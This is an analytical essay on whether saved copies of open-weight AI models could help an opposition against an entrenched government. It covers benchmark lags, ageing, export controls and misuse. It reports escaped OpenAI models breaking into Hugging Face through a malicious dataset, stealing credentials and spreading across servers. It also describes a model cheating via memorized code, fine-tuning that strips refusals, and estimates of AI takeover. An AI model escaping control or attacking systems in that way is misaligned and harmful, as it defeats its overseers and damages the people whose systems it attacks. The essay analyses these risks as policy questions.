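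Running a model across many home computers is slow because every token has to pass through every machine in turn. K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, with 20% for working memory, would need 53 gaming cards. If each hop between homes took 30 milliseconds, a token would take 1.6 seconds and a 10,000-token answer more than four hours. The group could make better use of the time by working on many questions at once. But all 53 owners would have to leave their computers on, one arrest would stop the model until somebody replaced the missing layers, and the steady traffic between the same 53 addresses would help anyone watching the network identify the group. Training a new model across scattered machines is even harder.

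The same 53 people would usually do better to run 53 separate copies of a smaller model and divide the work. Suppose the newspaper editor receives 10,000 pages of leaked documents in a language she doesn't read. At 600 tokens a page, the translation would be 6 million tokens long. One gaming card producing 50 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a 4-bit Qwen3-32B, would finish in about 33 hours. Ten supporters with a card each could do it in an evening, using a memory stick to share the files instead of a network.

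## How quickly a copy loses its value

The argument's fourth premise is that copies stay capable enough to matter. Suppose the newspaper editor has a model on a computer the police never find, but she can never get a newer one. Her copy will work as well in ten years as it does today, while the models her government uses keep improving. Whether her copy is still useful then depends on what she needs it to do.

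### How far new open models trail closed ones

The lag is how long open-weight models take to reach a capability level after a closed model first reaches it. Several groups measured it in 2026, and most of their estimates fall between four and eight months.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the best open model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compares models using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated them from many random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up with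 an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is generous to open models, and requiring the open model to have the higher score outright gives a lag of six months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, tests individual models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The method comes from educational testing, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions:

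p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model completes a task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI found the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

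The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. In one of AISI's simulated company networks, a model must plan and carry out a whole 32-step attack by itself, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

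The most recent of these estimates is for GLM-5.3, the next version. It appeared in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

| Evaluator | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open model on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
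| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have trained for. V4 Pro scored 90% on the public GPQA Diamond science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

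Edwards and Emberson also cite evidence that open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because developers tune these models more aggressively for public ones. The four-month figure that Edwards and Emberson give may therefore be too short. The newsletter Interconnects argues that CAISI's figure may be too long, because a few benchmarks such as PortBench heavily affect the overall score. It also notes that both Epoch and CAISI test models with only simple tools, while developers train them to work with more elaborate programming software.

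The estimates also measure slightly different things. CAISI judged one company's model, while Edwards and Emberson used whichever open model was best on each date, so their average includes the weeks between releases, when the best open model is getting older. The lag also varies by skill. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind on an Epoch test of whether a model can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. AISI found a longer lag on simulated attacks, which fits a pattern in which open models do worst on long tasks, though AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

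Mozilla's September report estimated the lag at 4.4 months by fitting trends to the length of task that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that this figure is for models running on commercial services. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. An opposition with little hardware therefore starts further behind than any of these lags suggests.

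A reasonable working estimate is that open-weight models are six months behind the public frontier and somewhat further behind the best models in existence. Edwards and Emberson can score only models with enough public results, and leading companies don't always release their best ones. The larger gap applies when the comparison is with an actor whose government can use unreleased models.

### A copy that nobody replaces

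The lag has stayed within a few months because developers keep publishing new open models. New releases don't update a saved copy, so its lag grows by one day every day.

Kimi K3.1 Pro fell further behind closed models in the four weeks after its release, according to data from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open models. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work, reports that on its release day the model matched a closed model from 64 days earlier. By 3 December, four weeks later, the same files were 93 days behind. Raschka uses a fixed early version of an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and that version may favor open models. On the firm's current index, K3.1 Pro has 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

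The size of the gap after releases stop follows from a simple formula:

gap = r × (L + t)

Here r is the yearly rise in the best score, L is the lag at the last release and t is the time since that release, with L and t in years. Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. With a lag of four months, the gap starts at about 5 points.

| Time since the last open release | Months behind the frontier | Gap, from a 4-month lag | Gap, from the 8 points Epoch measured |
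|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 points | 8 points |
| One year | 16 | 19 points | 22 points |
| Two years | 28 | 33 points | 36 points |

Edwards and Emberson measured an average gap of 8 points, more than the formula gives. Most of the difference probably comes from their generous standard for catching up, since six months of progress at this rate would be 7 points. The starting gap matters little after a year or two, because most of the gap by then comes from the time that has passed.

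GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. One year after the last open release, a saved copy would be more than those 17 points behind the frontier. A gap of 33 points is about the difference between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (126) and GPT-5.5 (158).

DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 provides a check on the formula. It scored 142, 5 points below OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model at the time. A copy saved then would have been 17 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro a year later, close to the predicted 19. Frontier scores then began rising faster. In late October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, still reported Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That left the saved copy 32 points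 behind, compared with the formula's prediction of about 25.

The best score rose 24 points in the about 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or 19 points a year. At that rate, a copy that was four months behind when releases stopped would be 44 points behind two years later. The assumption of 14 points a year now looks cautious, though one strong model doesn't establish a new trend.

None of this shows how large a gap has to be before it matters. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she writes that nobody she spoke to had a clear answer.

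### Tasks with a fixed standard

Some tasks don't get harder when other people have better AI. A Portuguese memo, for example, is no harder to translate after the interior ministry upgrades its models. In the testing formula, the memo's difficulty δ and the saved copy's capability θ stay the same, so the chance of a good translation is also unchanged.

Easy tasks also hide large differences between models. On the scale CAISI uses to report capability, 400 points multiply the odds of completing a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. What that means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

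| GPT-5.5's chance of success | V4 Pro's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98.6% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

Both models would be good enough for the task in the top row. For the task in the fourth row, V4 Pro would be close to useless. The formula simplifies by giving each model the same capability in every subject, whereas V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and was far behind in hacking.

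School mathematics shows how a task can come within reach of almost any model. RedMonk (2026) traces scores on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. In July 2023, a Llama model with 7 billion weights scored 15%, which RedMonk regards as little better than guessing. By late 2024, DeepSeek's model scored about 96%, as good as the closed Claude Sonnet, and in May 2026 an IBM model with 8 billion weights scored 93%. A saved copy of the IBM model should get the same score in 2036, however much closed models improve.

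Routine translation, drafting letters and writing ordinary programs probably belong here as well. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming and office tasks that made Anthropic rich. They also say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which seems exaggerated given how many companies hosted it. But if they are even roughly right, the reserve's usefulness depends heavily on when releases stop. A reserve frozen in early 2025 would have been good mainly for answering questions, while one frozen in late 2026 could also do many office jobs with little supervision.

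Medical and legal help ages faster, because the facts change. A copy saved in 2026 will have no record that regulators withdrew a drug in 2028 or that parliament rewrote the press law. Its general information about kidneys or contracts will still be sound, and a doctor who supplies the current guidelines can get useful help from it. The danger is that its answers will present the old law as certain to someone who has no way of checking.

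### Contests

Other tasks get harder as an opponent improves. If censors use each new model to find and block evasion tools, an unchanged copy will succeed less often every month at helping people get around censorship.

On CAISI's scale, leading American models took roughly eight months to advance from V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's. If a task became harder at that rate, a copy that began with a 50% chance of success would have about a 7% chance after eight months and 0.5% after sixteen. An opposition that depended on winning such a contest would need new models at least every few months.

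Open models are clearly behind closed ones in hacking, the best-measured contest. CAISI gave models known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser and scored how far they could exploit them. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) likewise puts K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

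An attacker can succeed with a model weaker than the best defensive AI if the target is badly defended. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. By working backwards from the fixes, the model built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. It was six or seven months behind the frontier at hacking, but it succeeded because the updates were slow to arrive. A ministry that takes months to update its computers would be exposed in the same way.

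A copy's usefulness for finding software flaws is likely to shrink with time. Governments can use frontier models to find and repair the easier flaws, and an old copy's training data covers less and less of the software in use. The security company Irregular examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 found flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of them, the model had used code memorized from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model could not do that with programs written after its training ended.

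Old copies are probably worse at defending than at attacking. An attacker can choose one neglected machine, while the editor has to protect every program on hers against any attack the police try. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that open tools favour defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Opposition groups are usually more like the hospital, since they have few technical staff and can't stop work to rebuild their systems.

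Persuasion is partly a contest, and a government with better models can answer every opposition leaflet within minutes and tailor its reply to each reader. But the quality of the writing is only one of the things that persuade people. A genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe may do more damage than any number of well-written denials can undo, and an old model can transcribe it. The opposition will probably first lose the ability to compete for attention against a flood of government material, which depends on the number of machines as well as on the model.

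Research speed matters most where results build on one another. If better AI helps the government's engineers develop the next model sooner, the government's lead will grow. An opposition using a frozen copy to develop a rival to the government's AI will almost certainly fail to catch up, but it can still use the copy for research that doesn't depend on outpacing anyone, such as studying water pollution.

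### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 attack

In the most widely cited case of an open model helping defenders, escaped OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face published its own account, *Security incident disclosure*, on 16 July 2026.

The attacker got in through a malicious dataset that used two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software to run its own code. The attacker then stole passwords and keys and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. An automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts detected the intrusion. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, and needed to know what the attacker had touched.

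Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, after the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had blocked much of this work. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company.

Accounts differ on whether the model also helped to end the attack. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had contained it "very quickly using this model", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. In its written disclosure, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis, and describes containing the attack by closing the two flaws, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. The written account is safer to rely on, though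 quick analysis would have shown the engineers which servers and credentials to deal with.

OpenAI later said that its models behind the attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. So an open model several months behind the frontier was useful against an attacker at the frontier. The skill needed to read a log stays mostly the same as attackers improve, although a cleverer attacker could have planted better decoys.

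The case is weak evidence about old copies, because GLM-5.2 had been out for only a month. Repeating the analysis with the original R1, then eighteen months old, would be a better test. Hugging Face also controlled its own servers and had a provider willing to help, and a dissident group could not count on either. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that within a week OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access.

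After the attack, Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency, since they may not have time once it begins. The same advice applies to dissidents.

### What fine-tuning, search and better tools restore

Holders can improve an old copy, and some kinds of ageing are easy to repair. The easiest fix for stale knowledge is search, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The editor's copy can then use this year's press law without having been trained on it. If the government has cut off the internet, she can use documents that friends bring in on a memory stick, though somebody has to keep that collection current.

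Fine-tuning can teach a model a local dialect, a new file format or the style of a particular court. It also removes refusals, so an open model need not refuse requests as the closed ones did for Hugging Face. It is much less effective at improving a model's general reasoning. For that, the holders would need many examples of hard problems solved well, and the best source of those is usually a stronger model, which they may not be able to access.

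Better instructions and tools can make the same weights perform better. Z.ai supplied CAISI with a short standard instruction for mathematics questions, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to find the best setup for them. Such improvements would continue after releases stopped, since programmers can keep improving the software around an unchanged model.

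Holders can also let a model try a task several times. If V4 Pro has a 7% chance of solving a task and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it about a 50% chance of at least one success, the same as a single attempt by GPT-5.5. Extra attempts can be cheap. For tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both solved reliably, AISI puts the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. AISI did not run V4 Pro on DeepSeek's own service, so the real cost may have been different.

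Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, as when a program either runs or crashes. They are dangerous if a failure alerts the police, and they don't help with a task the model can't do at all. In AISI's 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens per run.

Documents, tools and extra attempts could keep an old copy useful for many years on tasks with a fixed standard. They help much less in a contest with the government, which can give them to its newer models too.

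### If AI speeds up its own development

The ageing calculation assumes that the frontier advances at a steady rate. If AI speeds up its own development, as Forethought warns it may, a gap of a few months would represent a larger difference in capability each year. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts K3 about six months behind the frontier, a smaller gap than for earlier open models, but adds that "the months are denser now".

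If the yearly gain on Epoch's index doubled each year, from 14 points to 28 and then 56, the gap three years after the last open release would be 103 points, instead of the 47 that steady progress would give. For comparison, Baichuan-7B, a weak Chinese model from June 2023, is 84 points below Fable 5.2. These rates are invented, and the index may not stay meaningful over such distances, but they show how quickly an old copy could lose any chance of competing. AISI's results give some reason to take such acceleration seriously. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and it warns that the lag it has measured can't be used to predict whether open models will match them.

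Very capable AI could also turn tasks with a fixed standard into contests. The editor's model would still translate a leaked memo perfectly, but the government's AI might identify the leaker, break into the editor's computer, or release a hundred forged memos so that nobody believed the real one. On this view, it doesn't matter that old models keep their skills, because a far more intelligent AI would work against every useful thing an opposition does.

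This argument seems right for contests, where a frozen copy could be useless within months if progress accelerates sharply. It is less convincing as a claim about everything a copy can do. A government able to identify every leaker and enter every computer would defeat the editor however new her copy was. Where surveillance is less than perfect, an old copy on a computer with no network connection can still translate, summarise and give medical advice, and advances in the government's models will not make it worse at these tasks.

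Progress might also slow once a ruler felt secure. Competition between companies and between countries drives much of the present pace, and a ruler with no rivals left would have reasons to fear a more capable AI, including that its operators might use it against him. The gap between his AI and the copy would then stop growing, but probably only after the opposition had lost. The reply depends more on the period before that, while the ruler still needs people who could refuse him and the copy is still fairly new. The copy's help with organising those people would be far more useful then than ten years later.

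## Whether new open models will keep coming

The fourth premise, that copies stay capable enough to matter, depends on developers continuing to publish new models, because saved copies fall behind newer models. One willing developer would be enough, since everyone can copy what it publishes. But few organisations can train models close to the frontier. Most of those that publish such models are in China, and all the developers that publish them have reasons to stop.

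### Who can train a strong open model

A rule of thumb gives the computing that a training run takes:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

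An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At a rent of $2 an hour, one successful run would cost about $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. DeepSeek put V3's final run at $5.6 million by the same kind of calculation, so a strong open model can cost far less than a frontier one. Training one still takes thousands of chips and an experienced team.

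| Developer | Country | Recent open release | What might stop the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion weights | Its size brings it under China's draft export controls |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Its skill at hacking |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1-Flash, 552 billion weights | American sanctions on its suppliers |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen, in many sizes | It already keeps its best models closed |
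| Meta | United States | Muse Glimmer | It has kept a flagship closed |
| Reflection AI | United States | Beam, 501 billion weights | Nvidia may hire away its core team |

Moonshot led this group in November 2026, when its K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models on Agent Arena. Four of the six developers answer to the Chinese government, so a single decision in Beijing could stop most of the supply. Reflection released Beam, its first open model, in early October. According to Zhou, Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and is considering investing more or hiring its main engineers.

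### Why companies give weights away

A company that trails the leaders has good reasons to publish its model weights. Few customers will pay full price for the fifth-best model, but many developers will build on it if it is free, and its release puts pressure on the leaders to cut prices. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, adds that free models can raise demand for a company's other products and that outsiders may find safety flaws the company's own testers missed. The commercial reasons weaken as the company catches up, because more people would then pay for its models.

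Meta's record fits this only loosely. It released the weights of its Llama models while it was behind OpenAI and Google, then withheld those of their successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models. So a developer that stops releasing open models can start again. But Meta did not open Muse Spark, and a company can publish some models for years while withholding the ones it values most.

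Alibaba has withheld the weights of flagship models since at least January 2025. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that it launched the newest Qwen flagship without weights in November 2026. Alibaba's open models are the most downloaded in the world, but the company now adds little to the most capable part of the reserve.

The blogger Martin Alderson described a wider pattern in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, written before Muse Glimmer. Alibaba was increasingly releasing models through its own service first, and other developers were tightening their licences. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6, for instance, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. DeepSeek, however, had loosened its terms. The tighter licences matter little to a dissident,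 but they show that developers want more in return for their weights.

Alderson compares open models to generic drugs, which force the makers of branded ones to keep prices down. Dozens of companies host open models for less than a tenth of what frontier models cost per token. If the releases stopped, he expects a handful of laboratories to raise their prices, and he thinks the Chinese government might merge its developers into one or two, as it did with its train makers. That would also be bad for the reserve, because a ruler would need to control fewer companies. But he acknowledges that faster hardware could make a good enough model easier to train.

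Companies that profit from open models without selling access to them, such as Nvidia, which sells chips, have steadier reasons to keep releasing them. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026 with Mistral, Perplexity and other developers, which pools data, research and computing power to train open frontier models. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing models, the next strong open model would probably come from this coalition. But an American president could pressure Nvidia through its export licences.

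### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China bans or restricts. The commerce ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), places 23 of them under AI and invites comments until 15 November. China would ban the export of six of the AI entries and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

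One of the licensed entries covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an international law firm, it applies to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

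Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, enough to meet the second test. It would not meet the third on Agent Arena, where it ranked thirteenth overall. DeepSeek V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing that the first test requires and has a third of the weights that the second requires. The draft would therefore cover only the few open models that an opposition would most want in a contest with its government.

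Under other entries, China would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", its legal category for the data most important to national security, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", the category below. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note exceptions to the licence rule, such as when important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions. China would also ban exports of AI that meets specified thresholds and writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

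China's draft export controls on AI are lenient towards open release. They don't cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. For new releases, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences that take effect more or less on filing, according to its answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Automatic licences could also cover a Chinese company that installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad. Selling access through an app or programming interface would need no licence, nor would lightweight versions that run on a user's device.

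So a Chinese developer would need a licence to publish a top model's weights but not to sell the same model as a closed service. If licences really are automatic, the difference is some paperwork. Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what the quick process would mean in practice. He also thought the new requirements could delay or prevent deals in which foreign cloud companies host the strongest Chinese models, according to Shivam.

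One part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register any technology on the draft list before sending it abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. Exporters enter the recipient, the country and the expected price on the registration form. These details suit a contract with a foreign customer much better than an upload to Hugging Face, which has no particular recipient. Akin considers the scope of the registration duty unsettled.

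The consultation has since closed. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, defends the revision as routine and repeats that open-source releases will get automatic licences. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the amendments proposals on 3 December, although parts of the article seem to predate the end of the consultation.

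Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November, in the middle of the consultation, so the draft did not stop the strongest release of the autumn, though it may have changed what the model could do. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot and Tencent reduced their new models' ability to attack computer systems, and they link this and Alibaba's closed flagship to the proposed ban. The link is plausible for the reduced hacking ability but weaker for Alibaba, which was keeping flagships closed long before the draft.

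As written, the controls would probably slow few releases, but they matter for the reserve because a finished model would need official approval before publication. A Chinese government that wanted to end open releases could end the automatic granting of licences without passing a new law. It could also tell four companies to stop, and they would be unlikely to refuse, so the catalogue adds less to the government's power than its detailed rules suggest.

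### How limits on distillation could widen the lag

Developers who distil closed models benefit most from reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer, because a weaker model can learn from each step as well as the result. Without traces, a developer has to let its own model attempt problems many times and keep the successful attempts, which takes more computing power and works poorly on problems the model can't yet solve.

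In October 2026 Anthropic said other developers were extracting its Claude models' reasoning on an industrial scale, and it introduced defences, which Zhou describes. Users can no longer edit a conversation's history in ways that expose the reasoning, and older models can't read what newer ones produced. A two-stage system checks for bulk extraction, and Anthropic says its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Anthropic reduces the quotas of suspected accounts, then bans them. It also charges for some malicious requests even if they return nothing useful.

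Anthropic says these measures cut the reasoning that others could extract by 90 to 99% and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. The figures come from a company that loses business to the models in question. They also measure withheld text rather than lost capability, and a developer may still learn most of what it needs from the remaining text or from another provider. Anthropic itself urged other companies to adopt similar defences because the copying would otherwise move to them.

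If most closed developers did so, the lag could grow, though nobody has measured how much distillation helps open models catch up. If the lag doubled from six months to twelve, and the frontier kept rising 14 points a year on Epoch's index, new open models would be 14 points behind it instead of 7. That would hurt an opposition in contests with its government but make little difference to uses like translation.

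Small models would be affected less at first. Many were trained on the outputs of large open models, as DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 were, and nobody can limit access to a model whose weights are public. But Alderson points out that distillation also needs a strong base model to start from. If the large open releases stopped, developers of small models would lose their source of both new base models and new models to distill from.

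### Weapons as the main reason to stop

Governments and companies that want to restrict open weights mostly cite misuse, so supporters of the reserve have to answer that concern. Criminals already use open models. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Biological weapons are a bigger worry, because a single successful attack could kill millions.

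In mid-2025, an AI safety researcher tried to estimate how many more people would die if open models could give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models could do this. The estimate was around 100,000 extra deaths a year on average. In most years almost nobody would die, and nearly all of the average comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the researcher takes to have killed about 30 million people. In this estimate, such models raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

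A chance of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so an estimate of 100,000 requires either a chance of about 0.33% or some allowance for deadlier pandemics. The researcher calls the figure very uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many sufficiently competent people would want to attempt such an attack.

The same researcher still thought that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the larger danger that AI systems able to do all human intellectual work might take control from humans. The researcher put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights could help by letting people outside the AI companies study and retrain strong models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Public awareness would also make it harder for a group of people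 to carry out a coup with AI, which is the benefit most relevant to the argument about entrenchment.

The balance depends almost entirely on the 20% figure. Applied to 8 billion people, it means 1.6 billion expected deaths. Five years of misuse at 100,000 deaths a year would kill 500,000 people, so open release would save lives overall if it lowered the expected toll by more than one part in 3,200. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would see almost no benefit to offset those 500,000 deaths. The researcher agreed that the releases would not be worth it on ordinary economic grounds, with damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

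A critic replied that safety researchers had barely used the full weights of R1 and V3 and worked mostly with models of 8 or 32 billion weights. If so, developers could publish only small models and still preserve most of the benefit to research. The researcher conceded that the benefit was uncertain but expected people to use larger models over time. Publishing only small models would hurt the reserve more than it would hurt research, since small models are the weakest in contests.

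The researcher's conclusion was also narrow: people worried about takeover should not campaign against these releases, though the researcher would not campaign for them. The researcher expected open release to become harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or copy themselves and survive on the internet without help. Those are roughly the abilities that would make a frontier model most valuable to an entrencher, so on this view open releases should end just when the reserve would matter most.

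Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for many years, is similarly neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) because he expects open weights to end without anyone campaigning against them. He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after one happens. He also expects attackers to improve gradually. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and most attacks by private groups so far have killed nobody. He predicts that the government would panic and ban open models after an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people, or after a few billion dollars of hacking damage.

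Alexander acknowledges an obvious gap in this reasoning. Bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so no one may attempt an attack in the short period when it would cause only a small disaster. He thinks hacking would alarm people soon enough anyway. The events of 2026 partly support his prediction. Chinese developers cut back their models' hacking skills, but the United States had not banned open models by mid-October. The summer's most alarming attack, on Hugging Face, came from closed models, and an open model helped the defenders.

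If he is right, supporters of the reserve should expect releases to end suddenly, at a time when restrictions are popular. Many governments might act together after a frightening enough attack, which would make it harder to get new models from abroad. An entrencher could exploit such a moment without having caused it. The newspaper editor would then have to rely on the models she had already saved.

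### What delayed or tiered release would leave

Several proposals designed to address misuse would reduce the danger without ending open release. They differ greatly in what they would leave for an opposition to use.

The simplest option is a delay. One AI researcher has suggested that open models should ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world can examine new capabilities before everybody has them. If open models were about to catch up, the law would require a waiting period before anyone published a new model's weights. The researcher wanted this period to have a fixed length so that red tape and special interests could not prolong it. Defenders could use the model in the meantime, perhaps through its developer's service. Security researchers already do something similar when they tell a company about a flaw and wait before publishing it.

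If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a delay of one to two years would keep new open models 14 to 28 points behind. That gap is much larger than the present one, but it would grow only if frontier progress sped up. A copy that nobody replaces would be about 145 points behind after ten years at the same rate. For resisting someone who plans to rule for decades, late but regular releases are therefore far better than a recent model with no successor. Those releases depend on the waiting period ending on time, and a president who wanted to extend it could cite any recent attack.

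*Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing models in tiers according to how safe their developers can show them to be. Most would remain freely available. Credentialed researchers could apply to download the weights of the riskiest models that still had scientific value, as medical researchers do for the genetic and health records in UK Biobank. Others would work with a model inside a sandbox, a closed environment, without receiving the weights. The paper also raises the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

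These tiers differ greatly as sources of a reserve. A sandbox gives users no copy to keep, and its operator can close it. Approved downloads do produce copies, but the holders are universities and institutes on an official list. A new government could collect most of those copies by writing to everyone on the list. Copies in other countries would be safer, provided the programme had admitted foreign recipients.

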